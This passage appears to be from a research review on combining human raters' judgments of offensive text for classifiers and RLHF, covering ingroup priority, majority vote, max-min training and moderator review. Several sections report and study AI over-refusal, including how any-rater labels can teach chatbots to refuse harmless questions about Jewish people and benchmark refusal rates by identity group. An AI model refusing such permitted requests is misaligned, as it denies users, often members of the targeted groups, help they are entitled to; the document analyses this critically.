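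When a model is trained on pairs of responses, a group's ratings change what it learns only if the group ranks the responses differently from other raters. Each pair shows which response raters preferred but not by how much. The odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women. If men had rated every response a little less toxic, the order of the responses would have been the same, and training on men's ratings would have produced much the same model.

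Changing the group had modest effects. The table shows the average difference across the seven models, with both measures on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Ratings used for training | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters' instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

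Of the three comparisons, the one between women and men comes closest to testing priority, because the questions were about gender. But some questions concerned men, so women were not the ingroup for every response. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between using women's and men's ratings, so most of the improvement probably did not depend on which sex supplied the ratings.

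### Who judged the trained models?

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, rather than the people who supplied the ratings, judged the finished models, using a definition of toxicity that included rudeness, threats and attacks on cultural, racial or gender groups. Two human experts also scored 50 responses, and their scores matched GPT-4o mini's 85% of the time on average.

This matters most for the comparison of Black and White raters. Black participants rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did, but GPT-4o mini rated models trained on Black participants' ratings as less emotionally aware. Those models may have been worse at recognising users' feelings, or they may have written in a way that Black participants would rate highly and GPT-4o mini did not. Asking both groups to rate both sets of models would show which explanation is right.

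Evidence is mixed on whether GPT-4o mini favours some groups. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from GPT-4o mini and two other models with individual people's ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models agreed slightly more with White raters on offensiveness and politeness, but slightly more with non-White raters on one of the toxicity datasets. GPT-4o mini agreed less with men than with other raters on offensiveness, but more with men on comments from Wikipedia. Disagreement among the human raters predicted their agreement with the models far better than their demographics did.

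Brown and colleagues conclude that using language models to label text does not seriously under-represent any group. However, the models were up to about 5% more likely to agree with one group than another. Ali and colleagues' effects are also small, so a slight preference in the scoring could account for part of them. Brown and colleagues did not test judgements of emotional awareness. They also combined all non-White raters, so they could have missed a preference affecting only Black raters.

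Occhipinti and colleagues tested other models and found that they matched neither men's nor women's ratings more closely overall, but matched White raters' more closely than Black raters'. This makes the result for women and men more trustworthy than the one for Black and White raters.

### What did majority vote lose?

Ali and colleagues also compared five methods of handling disagreement between raters. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

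| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded to the nearest point | 0.229 |
| Most common rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. From this, the researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority vote suppresses minority views. But averaging the ratings reduced toxicity 45% more than majority vote, even though both methods leave one label for each response. Having more ratings to train on therefore cannot be the main reason that majority vote did worse.

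Majority vote was also at a disadvantage in this experiment. About three raters scored each response on a five-point scale. If they all gave different ratings, such as 2, 3 and 5, the researchers picked one of those ratings at random. This probably explains why majority vote did hardly better than using one rater. It might have done better with more raters, or with a yes-or-no question, where three raters always produce a majority.

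The experiment shows that averaging can preserve information that a majority vote among a few raters loses. It provides little evidence about the effects of giving one group priority, because both keeping every rating and averaging them give each rater the same weight.

Training a model to be less toxic could also make it refuse harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. A model that declined every question about women would get an excellent toxicity score. Ali and colleagues did not test their trained models for over-refusal or score them on helpfulness, although they had collected helpfulness ratings. They did give the models a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but a model can do well on that and still refuse to discuss sexism.

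Training on toxicity ratings alone also raised emotional awareness by 0.068. This suggests that the models were not simply refusing everything, because curt refusals would probably not raise that score. But polite, sympathetic refusals might score well on both measures.

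## When does priority become a veto for the most easily offended rater?

A rule meant to give a targeted group priority can let one person decide the label. Suppose five randomly chosen raters judge a text, only one of them belongs to the group, and that person's vote counts for more than four ordinary votes. The other four raters then can't outvote that person. If the group makes up 13% of the pool, about three-quarters of the texts with any rater from the group would have only one.

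Even giving a lone ingroup rater priority is not quite a veto, because that rater can clear a text as well as flag it. Under a most-offended-rater rule, anyone on the panel can flag a text, but no one can clear it alone. In Chen and Lee's simulation, letting any of five moderators remove a comment widened the gap in protection between a scarce group and everyone else.

### How false alarms add up

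Suppose each rater wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts, and raters make these mistakes independently. The chance that none of five raters flags a harmless text is 0.95 to the fifth power, or 77%, so a rule that flags a text if any rater does will wrongly flag the other 23%. With twenty raters, it will wrongly flag 64%. A majority vote of five would wrongly flag only 0.1%, and a majority vote of a larger panel would wrongly flag even less.

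Raters share some of their mistakes. If an alarming word misleads every rater about the same 5% of texts, a rule that flags a text when any rater objects will wrongly flag only those texts, however many raters are on the panel. Most panels probably fall between this case and one where raters' mistakes are fully independent.

Kumar and colleagues decided against scoring comments by their highest rating because it often came from a single outlier. Among comments with a median rating of "Not at all toxic", 72% had at least one rater out of five who saw some toxicity. Comments with this median made up 53% of the dataset, so using the highest rating would move about 38% of all comments from "not at all toxic" to "slightly toxic" or worse. The figure would be lower for a less contested set of comments. Some of the outliers may also have been right, for example if they were the only ingroup rater,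 but we can't tell which from the highest rating alone.

The raters who flag the most text are sometimes outside the group it targets. Raters who considered religion very important had 1.84 times the odds of calling a random comment toxic compared with those who considered it unimportant. The ratio for LGBTQ+ raters was 1.64. Very religious raters were also more numerous, at 31% of the pool. A randomly assigned panel of five would include at least one of them 84% of the time, and at least one LGBTQ+ rater 58% of the time. A rule that follows the most offended rater could therefore give very religious raters more influence than gay raters over posts about gay people.

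### How much worse is a missed harm than a false alarm?

A high rate of false alarms may be acceptable if missing a harmful text is much worse. Let *p* be the probability that a text is harmful, *M* the cost of missing a harmful text and *F* the cost of flagging a harmless one. The expected cost of not flagging the text is *pM*, and the expected cost of flagging it is (1 − *p*)*F*. Flagging is the cheaper choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*. If *r* stands for *M*/*F*, this becomes

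*p* > 1/(1 + *r*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *r* is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%.

A developer might treat the share of raters who flag a text as the probability that it is harmful. If one rater out of five flags it, that probability is 20%, and acting on the flag makes sense only if *r* is at least 4. With one flag out of twenty, *r* would have to be at least 19.

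But the share of flags can be a poor estimate of that probability. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments are harmful, and each rater independently flags 60% of the harmful comments and 5% of the harmless ones. The table shows the expected results for a panel of five:

| Flags required | Harmful comments flagged, out of 50 | Harmless comments flagged, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 34.1 | 1.1 |
| Two | 45.6 | 21.5 |
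| One | 49.5 | 214.9 |

Requiring two flags instead of three catches about 12 more harmful comments and adds 20 false alarms, which is worthwhile if *r* is above 1.8. Requiring only one flag catches about four more, but adds 193 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if *r* is above 50, because just 2% of the comments with exactly one flag are harmful. A developer who thinks a missed harm is four times as bad as a false alarm (*r* = 4) should require two flags here.

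It also matters who raised the flag. Suppose a harmful comment uses a code word that 80% of ingroup raters recognise, while outsiders flag it no more often than they flag harmless comments. If 5% of comments are harmful in this way, and the panel's one ingroup rater is the only person to flag a comment, that comment has a 46% chance of being harmful. Acting on the flag requires an *r* of only 1.2. A priority rule can use the rater's group membership to estimate *p* more accurately, whereas a most-offended-rater rule treats every lone flag alike and only lowers the threshold for acting.

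Whether a high *r* is reasonable depends on what happens to flagged texts. If a moderator will read them, a false alarm wastes a minute or two of work, while a missed threat could end in violence. If the platform deletes them automatically, a false alarm silences someone, who may be a member of the group the rule was meant to protect, such as a gay man using a reclaimed slur or a Muslim woman describing abuse she received.

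A platform can therefore use a low threshold for sending texts to moderators and a higher one for removing them. In the example, moderators would receive 264 comments under the one-flag rule, about 49 of them harmful. That may be manageable for a small forum but not for a site with millions of posts a day.

### When any group's objection is enough

A developer can reduce the influence of outliers by requiring objections from a majority of some group instead of from one person. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) used DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations between people and a chatbot, to study what different groups consider unsafe. The same 123 people judged every conversation, so most groups had far more raters per text than in the Kumar data.

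The researchers described each conversation with a list of features, such as whether the chatbot changed the subject. They then trained a simple model to reproduce each group's majority label using rules of the form "unsafe if these features occur together". Comparing the rules showed where the groups differed. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could be taken as medical advice. Raters with college degrees called this unsafe, while raters with a high school education or less called it safe.

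Most groups had rules that identified conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's, so that the combined model accounts for harm that any group sees.

This is a most-offended-rater rule applied to groups. The models treat a conversation as safe unless a rule flags it, so adding rules can only add flags. If a group thinks the majority has wrongly flagged something, its opinion has no effect. The groups are defined by age, education, gender and race, whether or not a conversation is about them, so the proposal doesn't give priority to targeted groups.

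False alarms can add up across groups as they do across raters. If 13 groups each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless text, at least one would do so 49% of the time. The real figure could be much lower, because large panels reduce each group's chance of error and groups that share members make some of the same mistakes. The risk is greatest for groups with few raters. Oesterling and colleagues found some of their estimates for racial groups less certain for this reason.

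The same models can help a developer decide which objections to act on. Raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something hateful, even when the chatbot responded well. Clearer instructions could fix that. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without challenging the user, which is a real disagreement about what a safe reply is. Under an any-rater rule, either objection would be enough to label the reply unsafe.

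### Training for the worst-off group

Developers face a similar choice when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices will mostly reflect the largest group. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that this averaging systematically disadvantages minorities.

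In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed training a language model for whichever group is worst off. Their method first sorts raters into groups by their choices and trains a reward model for each group. At every training step, it finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward. It also penalises the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

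Suppose response A earns a reward of 0.9 from the majority and 0.2 from the minority, while response B earns 0.6 and 0.5. If the majority is 80% of the population, A has the higher average, 0.76 compared with 0.58. The max-min method selects B because B's lowest reward is 0.5, while A's is 0.2.

In one experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted cheerful film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced cheerful reviews that were too long, while the max-min method produced reviews that were both cheerful and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences were compatible. In a larger experiment, GPT-4 played the raters and judged the results. When one group outnumbered another ten to one, the smaller group preferred an ordinary RLHF model's answers to the original model's 45% of the time. With the max-min model, this rose to 60%, and the larger group was no worse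 off. The test had only 50 questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, and neither experiment concerned offensive text.

The max-min method can give control to the group that is hardest to please. If one group dislikes nearly every response, its reward will always be the lowest, and training will keep following its preferences even when doing so barely improves that reward. This group may not be the one a text targets. For example, when a chatbot answers questions about Islam, the least satisfied group might be people who are hostile to Muslims.

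It is also hard to tell which group is worst off. The reward models learn from comparisons, which depend only on the difference between two responses' rewards. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would leave its predicted choices unchanged, but could stop it from counting as the worst-off group. A developer therefore needs information beyond the comparisons to put the groups' rewards on a common scale.

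Some rules are less extreme than the max-min method. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats max-min as the limiting case, as *p* goes to minus infinity, of a family of rules with a parameter *p*. In the standard family of this kind, *p* = 1 gives the ordinary average, and lower values give more weight to low rewards. With *p* = −1 and the groups weighted by size, response A scores 0.53 and response B scores 0.58, so B wins even though the majority's reward still counts.

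Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the max-min method served them poorly when they supplied less than about 20% of the data. The method had learned each group's reward model separately, so a small group's model was inaccurate, and training for the worst-off group then relied on a bad estimate of what it wanted.

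Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let a model respond differently to users from different groups, so that no one group decides for everyone. They tested the idea on people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best single choice would have been 28% better than what a standard method provided, but only 8% better than what theirs did. Their method still needs more comparisons as the smallest group shrinks. More importantly, a coffee affects only the person who drinks it, whereas a text about a group can harm people who never asked for it. Giving Muslims respectful answers about Islam would not protect them from hostile answers the same model gives other people.

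### How a false alarm becomes a refusal

Suppose a developer has five raters judge a chatbot's answers to harmless questions about Jewish history. The raters are nervous about the topic, so each wrongly flags 15% of the answers. If their errors are independent, a majority vote would flag 2.7% of the answers, but a rule that lets any single rater flag an answer would flag 56%.

A classifier trained on the any-rater labels will learn that an ordinary answer about Jewish history is probably unsafe. A chatbot that uses the classifier to check its answers could then block most such answers. If the developer uses the labels to train the chatbot itself, a polite refusal will usually score higher than a useful answer, because a refusal contains little for anyone to flag. The chatbot may learn to refuse whenever a question mentions Jewish people.

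The any-rater rule makes over-refusal more likely, but developers can counteract this by also rewarding helpful answers or by including harmless questions about the same groups in training.

### Refusals that involve identity groups

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models that anyone can download. One of their tests, OR-Bench, contains harmless requests that look dangerous and a smaller set of harmful ones. These are the results for four of the models:

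| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

The two kinds of mistake were almost uncorrelated across all the models (*r* = −0.03). Qwen made few of either, and Airavata made many of both. A developer can therefore sometimes reduce harmful answers without causing more refusals, by making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

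Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless Toxigen prompts overall, but 11.5% of those about Latinos and 16.3% of those about Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. The larger and newer Llama-3.3-70B refused only 2% of the harmless Toxigen prompts.

Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Their detailed results support this mainly for Airavata, which gave harmful answers to 9% of hostile prompts about mental disability. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B gave harmful answers less often to prompts about mental disability than to prompts about most other groups.

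Refusal rates can also depend on the identity a user gives the model. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models by telling them to answer as a particular kind of person, then giving them harmless tasks such as rating how offensive a text was. The models refused 14.7% of the time on average when answering as a Black person, 12.3% as a white person, 8.3% as a Muslim and 4.3% as a man. The high rate for a white person suggests that mentioning any race, minority or not, triggered many of the refusals.

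The choice of model mattered far more than identity. On the offensiveness task, Llama2-13B refused 87% of the time and Llama3.2-3B refused 0.1% of the time. Newer Qwen models also refused almost nothing, but Google's Gemma 2 models refused more than their predecessors. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues think that earlier research overestimated the effect of identity.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics for users who stated their own identity. Google's Gemma-3-12B failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often when the user said "I'm Black" than when the user said "I'm White". It failed slightly less often for users who said they were Singaporean than for those who said they were White. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused anyone.

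Nearly all of Gemma's 1,743 failures were what the researchers call soft refusals, such as asking for the full prompt. Only 38 were outright refusals, and users who said they were White received more of those than any other group. Black users still had to ask again more often, but safety training may not be the reason.

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models refuse requests naming transgender, Jewish or Muslim people more often than requests naming men or Americans. This is evidence that models treat groups differently, but not necessarily of over-refusal, since refusing a harmful request is the right response.

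Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its much stronger Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. An average can hide a higher rate for one group, so separate figures for each group would be useful.

When over-refusal involves identity, the people refused are often members of the groups that safety training is meant to protect. They are likely to ask about their own history, religion or health, and they may mention who they are when they do.

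None of this evidence links over-refusal to giving targeted groups priority. The studies measured finished models without varying whose ratings they were trained on, so the refusals could come from the training examples, the developer's written policies or a separate filter. A direct test would train the same model several times on the same ratings, combining them by majority vote, by ingroup majority and by an any-rater rule in separate runs, and then ask each version harmless questions about the targeted groups. Ingroup priority might even reduce refusals, because outgroup raters often overestimate what a group will find harmful.

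### Strategic raters and powerful groups

A rater could also flag a text dishonestly, to suppress an opinion they dislike, or falsely claim to belong to a group so as to influence its labels. Suppose 10% of the people who claim membership are impostors who flag every text criticising a certain politician. If three supposed members judge each text, at least one will be an impostor 27% of the time, and under an any-rater rule that one flag is enough to label the text offensive. At least two will be impostors only 2.8% of the time, so a rule that requires an ingroup majority is much harder to manipulate.

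How a rule combines scores also affects whether raters gain by exaggerating. If the label depends on the average of five ratings, a rater who thinks a text deserves a 2 can raise the average by 0.4 by giving it a 4. In a yes-or-no majority vote, a rater who wants the text flagged can do no more than vote to flag it. Majority voting therefore removes the incentive to exaggerate, but an organised group can still vote together.

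Paid raters who receive random texts have little reason to cheat. The danger is greater when people choose which posts to report, because campaigners can then target an opponent. A platform can assign texts at random, limit how many labels one person influences and include some texts whose labels are not in dispute. It should compare a rater's record with those of other ingroup raters, because a comparison with the whole pool would make honest disagreement with the majority look like cheating.

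Powerful people can also be the targets of a text. If "police officers" or "members of the ruling party" count as a targeted group, a priority rule would let them judge complaints about their own conduct. A platform could limit priority to groups defined by traits such as race, religion, disability and sexual orientation, and exclude those defined by job or political party. It could also distinguish attacks on people for belonging to a group from claims about what particular members have done.

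A list of traits is not enough to decide which groups get priority, because a large religion may dominate one country and face persecution in another. The earlier arguments for priority would give a dominant religion a weaker claim to extra influence than a small one, even though a text can insult either. A group that is already well represented among raters doesn't need extra weight to correct its representation, and it has less special knowledge to offer if everyone learns its customs and history at school. The platform would have to judge this separately for each country, and it might face pressure from the government or majority whose claim it rejects.

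### Quorums, majorities and cautious estimates

A required ingroup majority is the simplest safeguard against one member deciding for the rest. The table shows how often different rules would flag three texts, which 5%, 20% and 60% of the group find offensive:

| Rule | 5% object | 20% object | 60% object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five members | 23% | 67% | 99% |
| At least two of five | 2% | 26% | 91% |
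| One member decides | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 10% | 65% |
| Majority of five | 0.1% | 6% | 68% |

A majority rule with five raters almost never flags the text that 5% of members object to, but about a third of the time it misses the text that most members find offensive. Requiring only two flags misses that text much less often, but it also flags a quarter of texts that only 20% of members object to. The two-flag rule could be sensible for sending texts to a moderator, with a majority required for automatic removal.

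A quorum is the minimum number of ingroup ratings a text needs before the priority rule applies. Raising it from one to three cuts the false-alarm rate for the first text from 5% to 0.7%. But with five random raters per text, a group that makes up 13% of the pool would meet a quorum of three on only 1.8% of texts. The fallback rule would then apply to nearly every text unless the developer recruited ingroup raters.

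A third safeguard pulls the group's average towards the overall average when few members have rated a text. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If *n* members give an average rating of *g*, and the overall average is *m*, the estimate is

(*ng* + *km*) / (*n* + *k*)

where *k* sets how many ratings the overall average is worth. Suppose *k* is 4 and the overall average is 0.5. If one member gives the text a 4, the estimate is (4 + 2)/5 = 1.2, below the cutoff of 2. If five members all give it a 4, the estimate is 22/9, or 2.4, and the text is labelled toxic. One angry rater can no longer decide the label, but several who agree still can.

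Shrinkage also works when ingroup raters see less harm. If the overall average for a reclaimed slur is 2.6 and one member gives it a 0, the estimate is 2.1 and the slur is still labelled toxic. A 0 from a second member lowers the estimate to 1.7 and changes the label.

However, shrinkage pulls the estimate towards the view that the priority rule was supposed to correct, most strongly for the smallest groups. The right *k* depends on how much members differ from one another and how far the group's view usually is from everyone else's. A developer should estimate *k* from texts that target the group. The group may rate other texts much as everyone else does, so using all texts could make *k* too large and erase the group's differences on the texts that target it.

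Learning from a group's ratings of other texts can reduce this problem. Mukherjee and colleagues use everyone's data to learn which features of a response people care about, then use each group's data to learn how much weight that group gives each feature. In their experiments on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this improved win rates by up to 20% compared with the max-min method. For offensive text, a model could learn to recognise insults and threats from the shared data, and learn how group members feel about particular words from their own ratings. But the shared data will not help with a new code word that only group members recognise, so the model would still need ratings from several of them.

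## Can the group's view be used without letting it decide the label?

Quorums and shrinkage stop a single member from deciding a label, but the group's ratings still help determine it. A developer could instead include those ratings in what a classifier learns to predict, use them to decide when to ask a moderator, let users base their own filters on them, or draw on them when writing a policy.

### Keeping the spread of ratings

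A soft label records the share of raters who chose each answer. If two raters call a post hateful and one calls it merely offensive, the soft label is 67% hateful and 33% offensive. A classifier can learn from this label by minimising

−(2/3) ln *p* − (1/3) ln(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability it gives to "hateful". The result is 0.64 when *p* is 2/3 and 1.03 when *p* is 0.95, so training penalises the classifier for being too sure. If it learned from the majority label instead, the best value of *p* would be 1.

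In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) kept more of the original information by giving a classifier a separate output for each rater. The outputs share one language model, and training counts errors only for the people who rated each text. One of their datasets had 27,665 posts from the social network Gab and 18 raters, about three of whom rated each post, so the classifier had to predict the ratings of the other 15 or so. On seven tasks, this method did at least as well as training on majority labels. Disagreement among the outputs also predicted disagreement among the raters better than the usual measures of a classifier's uncertainty did.

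The researchers took a majority vote of all the outputs to get a label, so a small group could still be outvoted. But if three of the 18 raters belonged to the group that a post targets, a developer who knew this could look at the predictions for those three separately. A soft label does not allow this, because a share of 17% could come from those three or from any other three.

### A test on hate and offence

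Muhumuza and colleagues compared these methods on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three raters each labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". The raters disagreed about 950 of the test posts. They split between "hate speech" and "offensive" on 405 of these (42.6%), which matters to a platform that removes hate speech but allows offensive posts. At least one rater chose "normal" on the other 57.4%.

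| Result | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy when raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on splits between hate speech and offensive | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on those splits | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Neither alternative made the classifier noticeably more accurate on the posts that raters split between "hate speech" and "offensive". The researchers see an improvement in calibration, meaning that the classifier's confidence better matched how often it was right. Lower confidence on wrong answers would help a moderator decide which labels to doubt. However, averaging the outputs for 106 raters tends to lower confidence, and the paper does not report whether confidence also fell on correct answers.

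The low accuracy is weaker evidence against soft labels than it looks. The paper seems to count the majority label as the correct answer, and a majority of three depends partly on which three people rated the post. Suppose 60% of all possible raters would call a post hate speech and 40% would call it offensive. When three of them split two to one, the majority chooses "hate speech" 60% of the time. A classifier that predicted the shares perfectly would match the majority label on only 60% of such posts, which is about what the soft-label classifier achieved. A better test would compare the classifier's predicted shares with the ratings of a much larger panel.

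Carelessness probably does not explain most of the splits. Raters highlighted the words that led to their decision, and 58% of pairs who chose different labels had at least half of their highlighted words in common. They seem to have noticed the same things but disagreed about where offence becomes hate speech. HateXplain does not record the raters' demographics, so the study can't show whether members of the targeted groups judged this differently from everyone else.

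### Clusters of raters and predictions of individuals

A separate output for each rater is impractical when thousands of people contribute a few ratings each. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, instead sorted raters into a few clusters by how often they agreed, and trained one output per cluster. They found that, across 40 datasets in 18 languages, this predicted labels better than training on the majority vote or modelling every rater separately.

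Their method needs only anonymous rater IDs, so it could work for the many old datasets that lack demographic data on raters. But a cluster of people who rate alike may not correspond to any social group. A majority vote decides each cluster's label, so a few members of a targeted group could be outvoted there too. The researchers also scored their classifiers against majority labels, and those scores cannot show how well a method preserves a minority's view.

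The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition scored predictions against the ratings themselves. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe two tasks: predicting the share of raters who would choose each answer, and predicting what each rater would choose. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and logical inference, so the results apply only indirectly to offensive text.

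On irony, the winning system's predicted shares were off by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for a baseline that always predicted the most common split. Its predictions for individual raters were wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always predicting the most common answer. No other team clearly beat the baseline for individual raters.

The three best systems overall first predicted each rater's answer, then added up those predictions to get the shares. The winner showed a language model examples of each rater's past answers. This helped a great deal, but adding demographics made almost no difference. Another team, however, found that nationality and ethnicity improved its smaller model. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new raters.

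Even perfect predictions would not settle whether to keep or remove a post on which the groups disagree.

### Sending disputed texts to a moderator

A platform could follow the majority's view by default, but send a text to a moderator when a classifier predicts that the targeted group would disagree, as Fleisig and colleagues suggest. The group's predicted view would then prompt a review, and the moderator would decide the label.

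Several systems already choose texts for review, but they look for disagreement among people in general. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) sends a comment to a moderator if the classifier cannot rule out either label, or if its predicted range for rater disagreement is too wide. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave five copies of a language model different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Comparing the copies' decisions and reasons predicted which posts would divide human raters with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for counting the copies' votes. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

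The copies split three to two on 762 of the 1,000 test posts, so sending every split to a moderator would save little work. None of the five copies represented the targeted group. Adding two more, one that took a victim's perspective and one that focused on procedure, raised the F1 score only from 0.59 to 0.60.

Overall disagreement among raters is a poor measure of how much a small group differs from everyone else. If a group makes up 13% of raters, and all of its members but no other raters would flag a post, the overall share is 13%, which looks close to a consensus that the post is harmless. If half of every group would flag a post, overall disagreement is at its maximum, even though the groups do not differ.

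A classifier's confidence can be an even worse guide. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial classifier on 142,658 comments and found that its confidence was no better than chance at identifying the ones that divided people most. It worked much better to ask the classifier six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was an insult or a threat, and measure the uncertainty of each answer. But confidence was the better signal for reducing the damage from mistakes, because reviewing the most divisive comments does not always prevent the most damage.

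Yadav's cost formula shows why. It adds the cost of a review to the earlier weighing of missed harms against false alarms. Suppose a missed harm costs 5, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5. If a comment has a probability *p* of being harmful, leaving it up costs 5*p* on average and removing it costs 1 − *p*. A review costs least when *p* is between 10% and 50%, because both of those costs are then above 0.5. It saves the most at about 17%. At 50%, where people disagree most, removing the comment costs the same as reviewing it.

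This formula can also hide a group's objection. Suppose the predicted share of people who would flag a comment is 5% overall but 80% within the targeted group. Under the formula, the platform leaves the comment up if it uses 5% as the chance of harm and removes it if it uses 80%. Neither figure is in the range that leads to a review, so the platform has to compare the two predictions and review the comment when they lead to different actions.

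### How many texts would need review?

The number depends on how often the views differ and how accurately a classifier predicts the difference. Let *T* be the number of texts about identifiable groups and *d* the share on which the ingroup's label differs from the majority's. If the classifier catches a share *s* of these and wrongly selects a share *f* of the rest, the number sent for review is

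*T*[*ds* + (1 − *d*)*f*]

Imagine a site with a million posts a day, of which 20,000 concern such groups. Suppose the classifier catches 70% of the real differences and wrongly selects 15% of the other posts about these groups:

| Assumed disagreement rate | Posts sent for review | Real differences among them | Real differences missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,550 | 700 | 300 |
| 10% | 4,100 | 1,400 | 600 |
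| 27.5% | 6,025 | 3,850 | 1,650 |

ModelCitizens reports the highest rate, which probably overstates how often the groups' views really differ. At 10%, spending a minute on each post would take about 68 hours a day, or roughly ten moderators working seven-hour shifts. Having a panel of three review each post would take 29 moderators.

If the site ran the classifier on all million posts without first checking whether they concerned a group, the same 15% error rate would send almost 150,000 harmless or undisputed posts for review. A modest improvement in *f* would therefore save more work than a large change in the assumed disagreement rate.

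For comparison, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. About 0.29% were hateful, and roughly half of these were among the 3.2% of tweets that classifiers scored highest. On the imaginary site, moderators reviewing the top 3.2% would read 32,000 posts a day to find about 1,450 hateful ones. Another 4,100 posts would add 13% to that work.

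The extra work could still do harm if it took moderators away from clear cases. Tonneau and colleagues found that 80% of hateful tweets were still online five months later. They estimate that Twitter's reported number of moderators could have prevented only about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. But they estimate that preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, so the shortage was partly a choice.

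Sending fewer texts to ingroup reviewers would also spare them some distress. Muhumuza and colleagues warn that reading slurs and threats against one's own community is psychologically harmful. They call for fair pay, content warnings, mental-health support and voluntary participation. In the example, three ingroup members would together have to give 60,000 ratings a day to cover every post about the groups, but only 12,300 to cover the posts selected for review. Three people could not do either, so the site would need a large pool of reviewers.

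Who reviews the texts matters as much as which texts they review. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, cite two studies in which moderators of the same Reddit community disagreed about 13% and 23% of comments, so when one moderator decides alone, the outcome depends partly on who is on duty. Their system predicts how each moderator would vote and recommends a panel when the predicted votes are split. On a large toxicity dataset, sending a third of cases to panels made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. With a real rule from a Reddit forum, 60% of cases had to go to panels to achieve this.

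Venire lets any available moderators vote and follows the majority. If few of them belong to the targeted group, they could confirm the view the review was supposed to test. A platform would need to include group members or at least show reviewers the group's predicted rating and, where possible, the group's reasons. It would also have to decide whether a post stays up during the review.

### Letting people set their own filters

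A platform can avoid some of these decisions by letting each user choose what to see. One gay man could keep posts that use a reclaimed slur, while another could hide them. The platform could offer a simple slider for how much offensive language to allow or, more ambitiously, learn from each user's own ratings.

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could learn such personal standards. They asked 100 Americans to rate the same 150 requests to an AI system, most of them borderline, from 0 ("completely benign") to 100 (maximum potential harm). The models were given a person's ratings of 100 requests and predicted that person's ratings of the other 50. The predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were off by an average of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it was given the whole group's average ratings instead and 26.3 when it was given no ratings.

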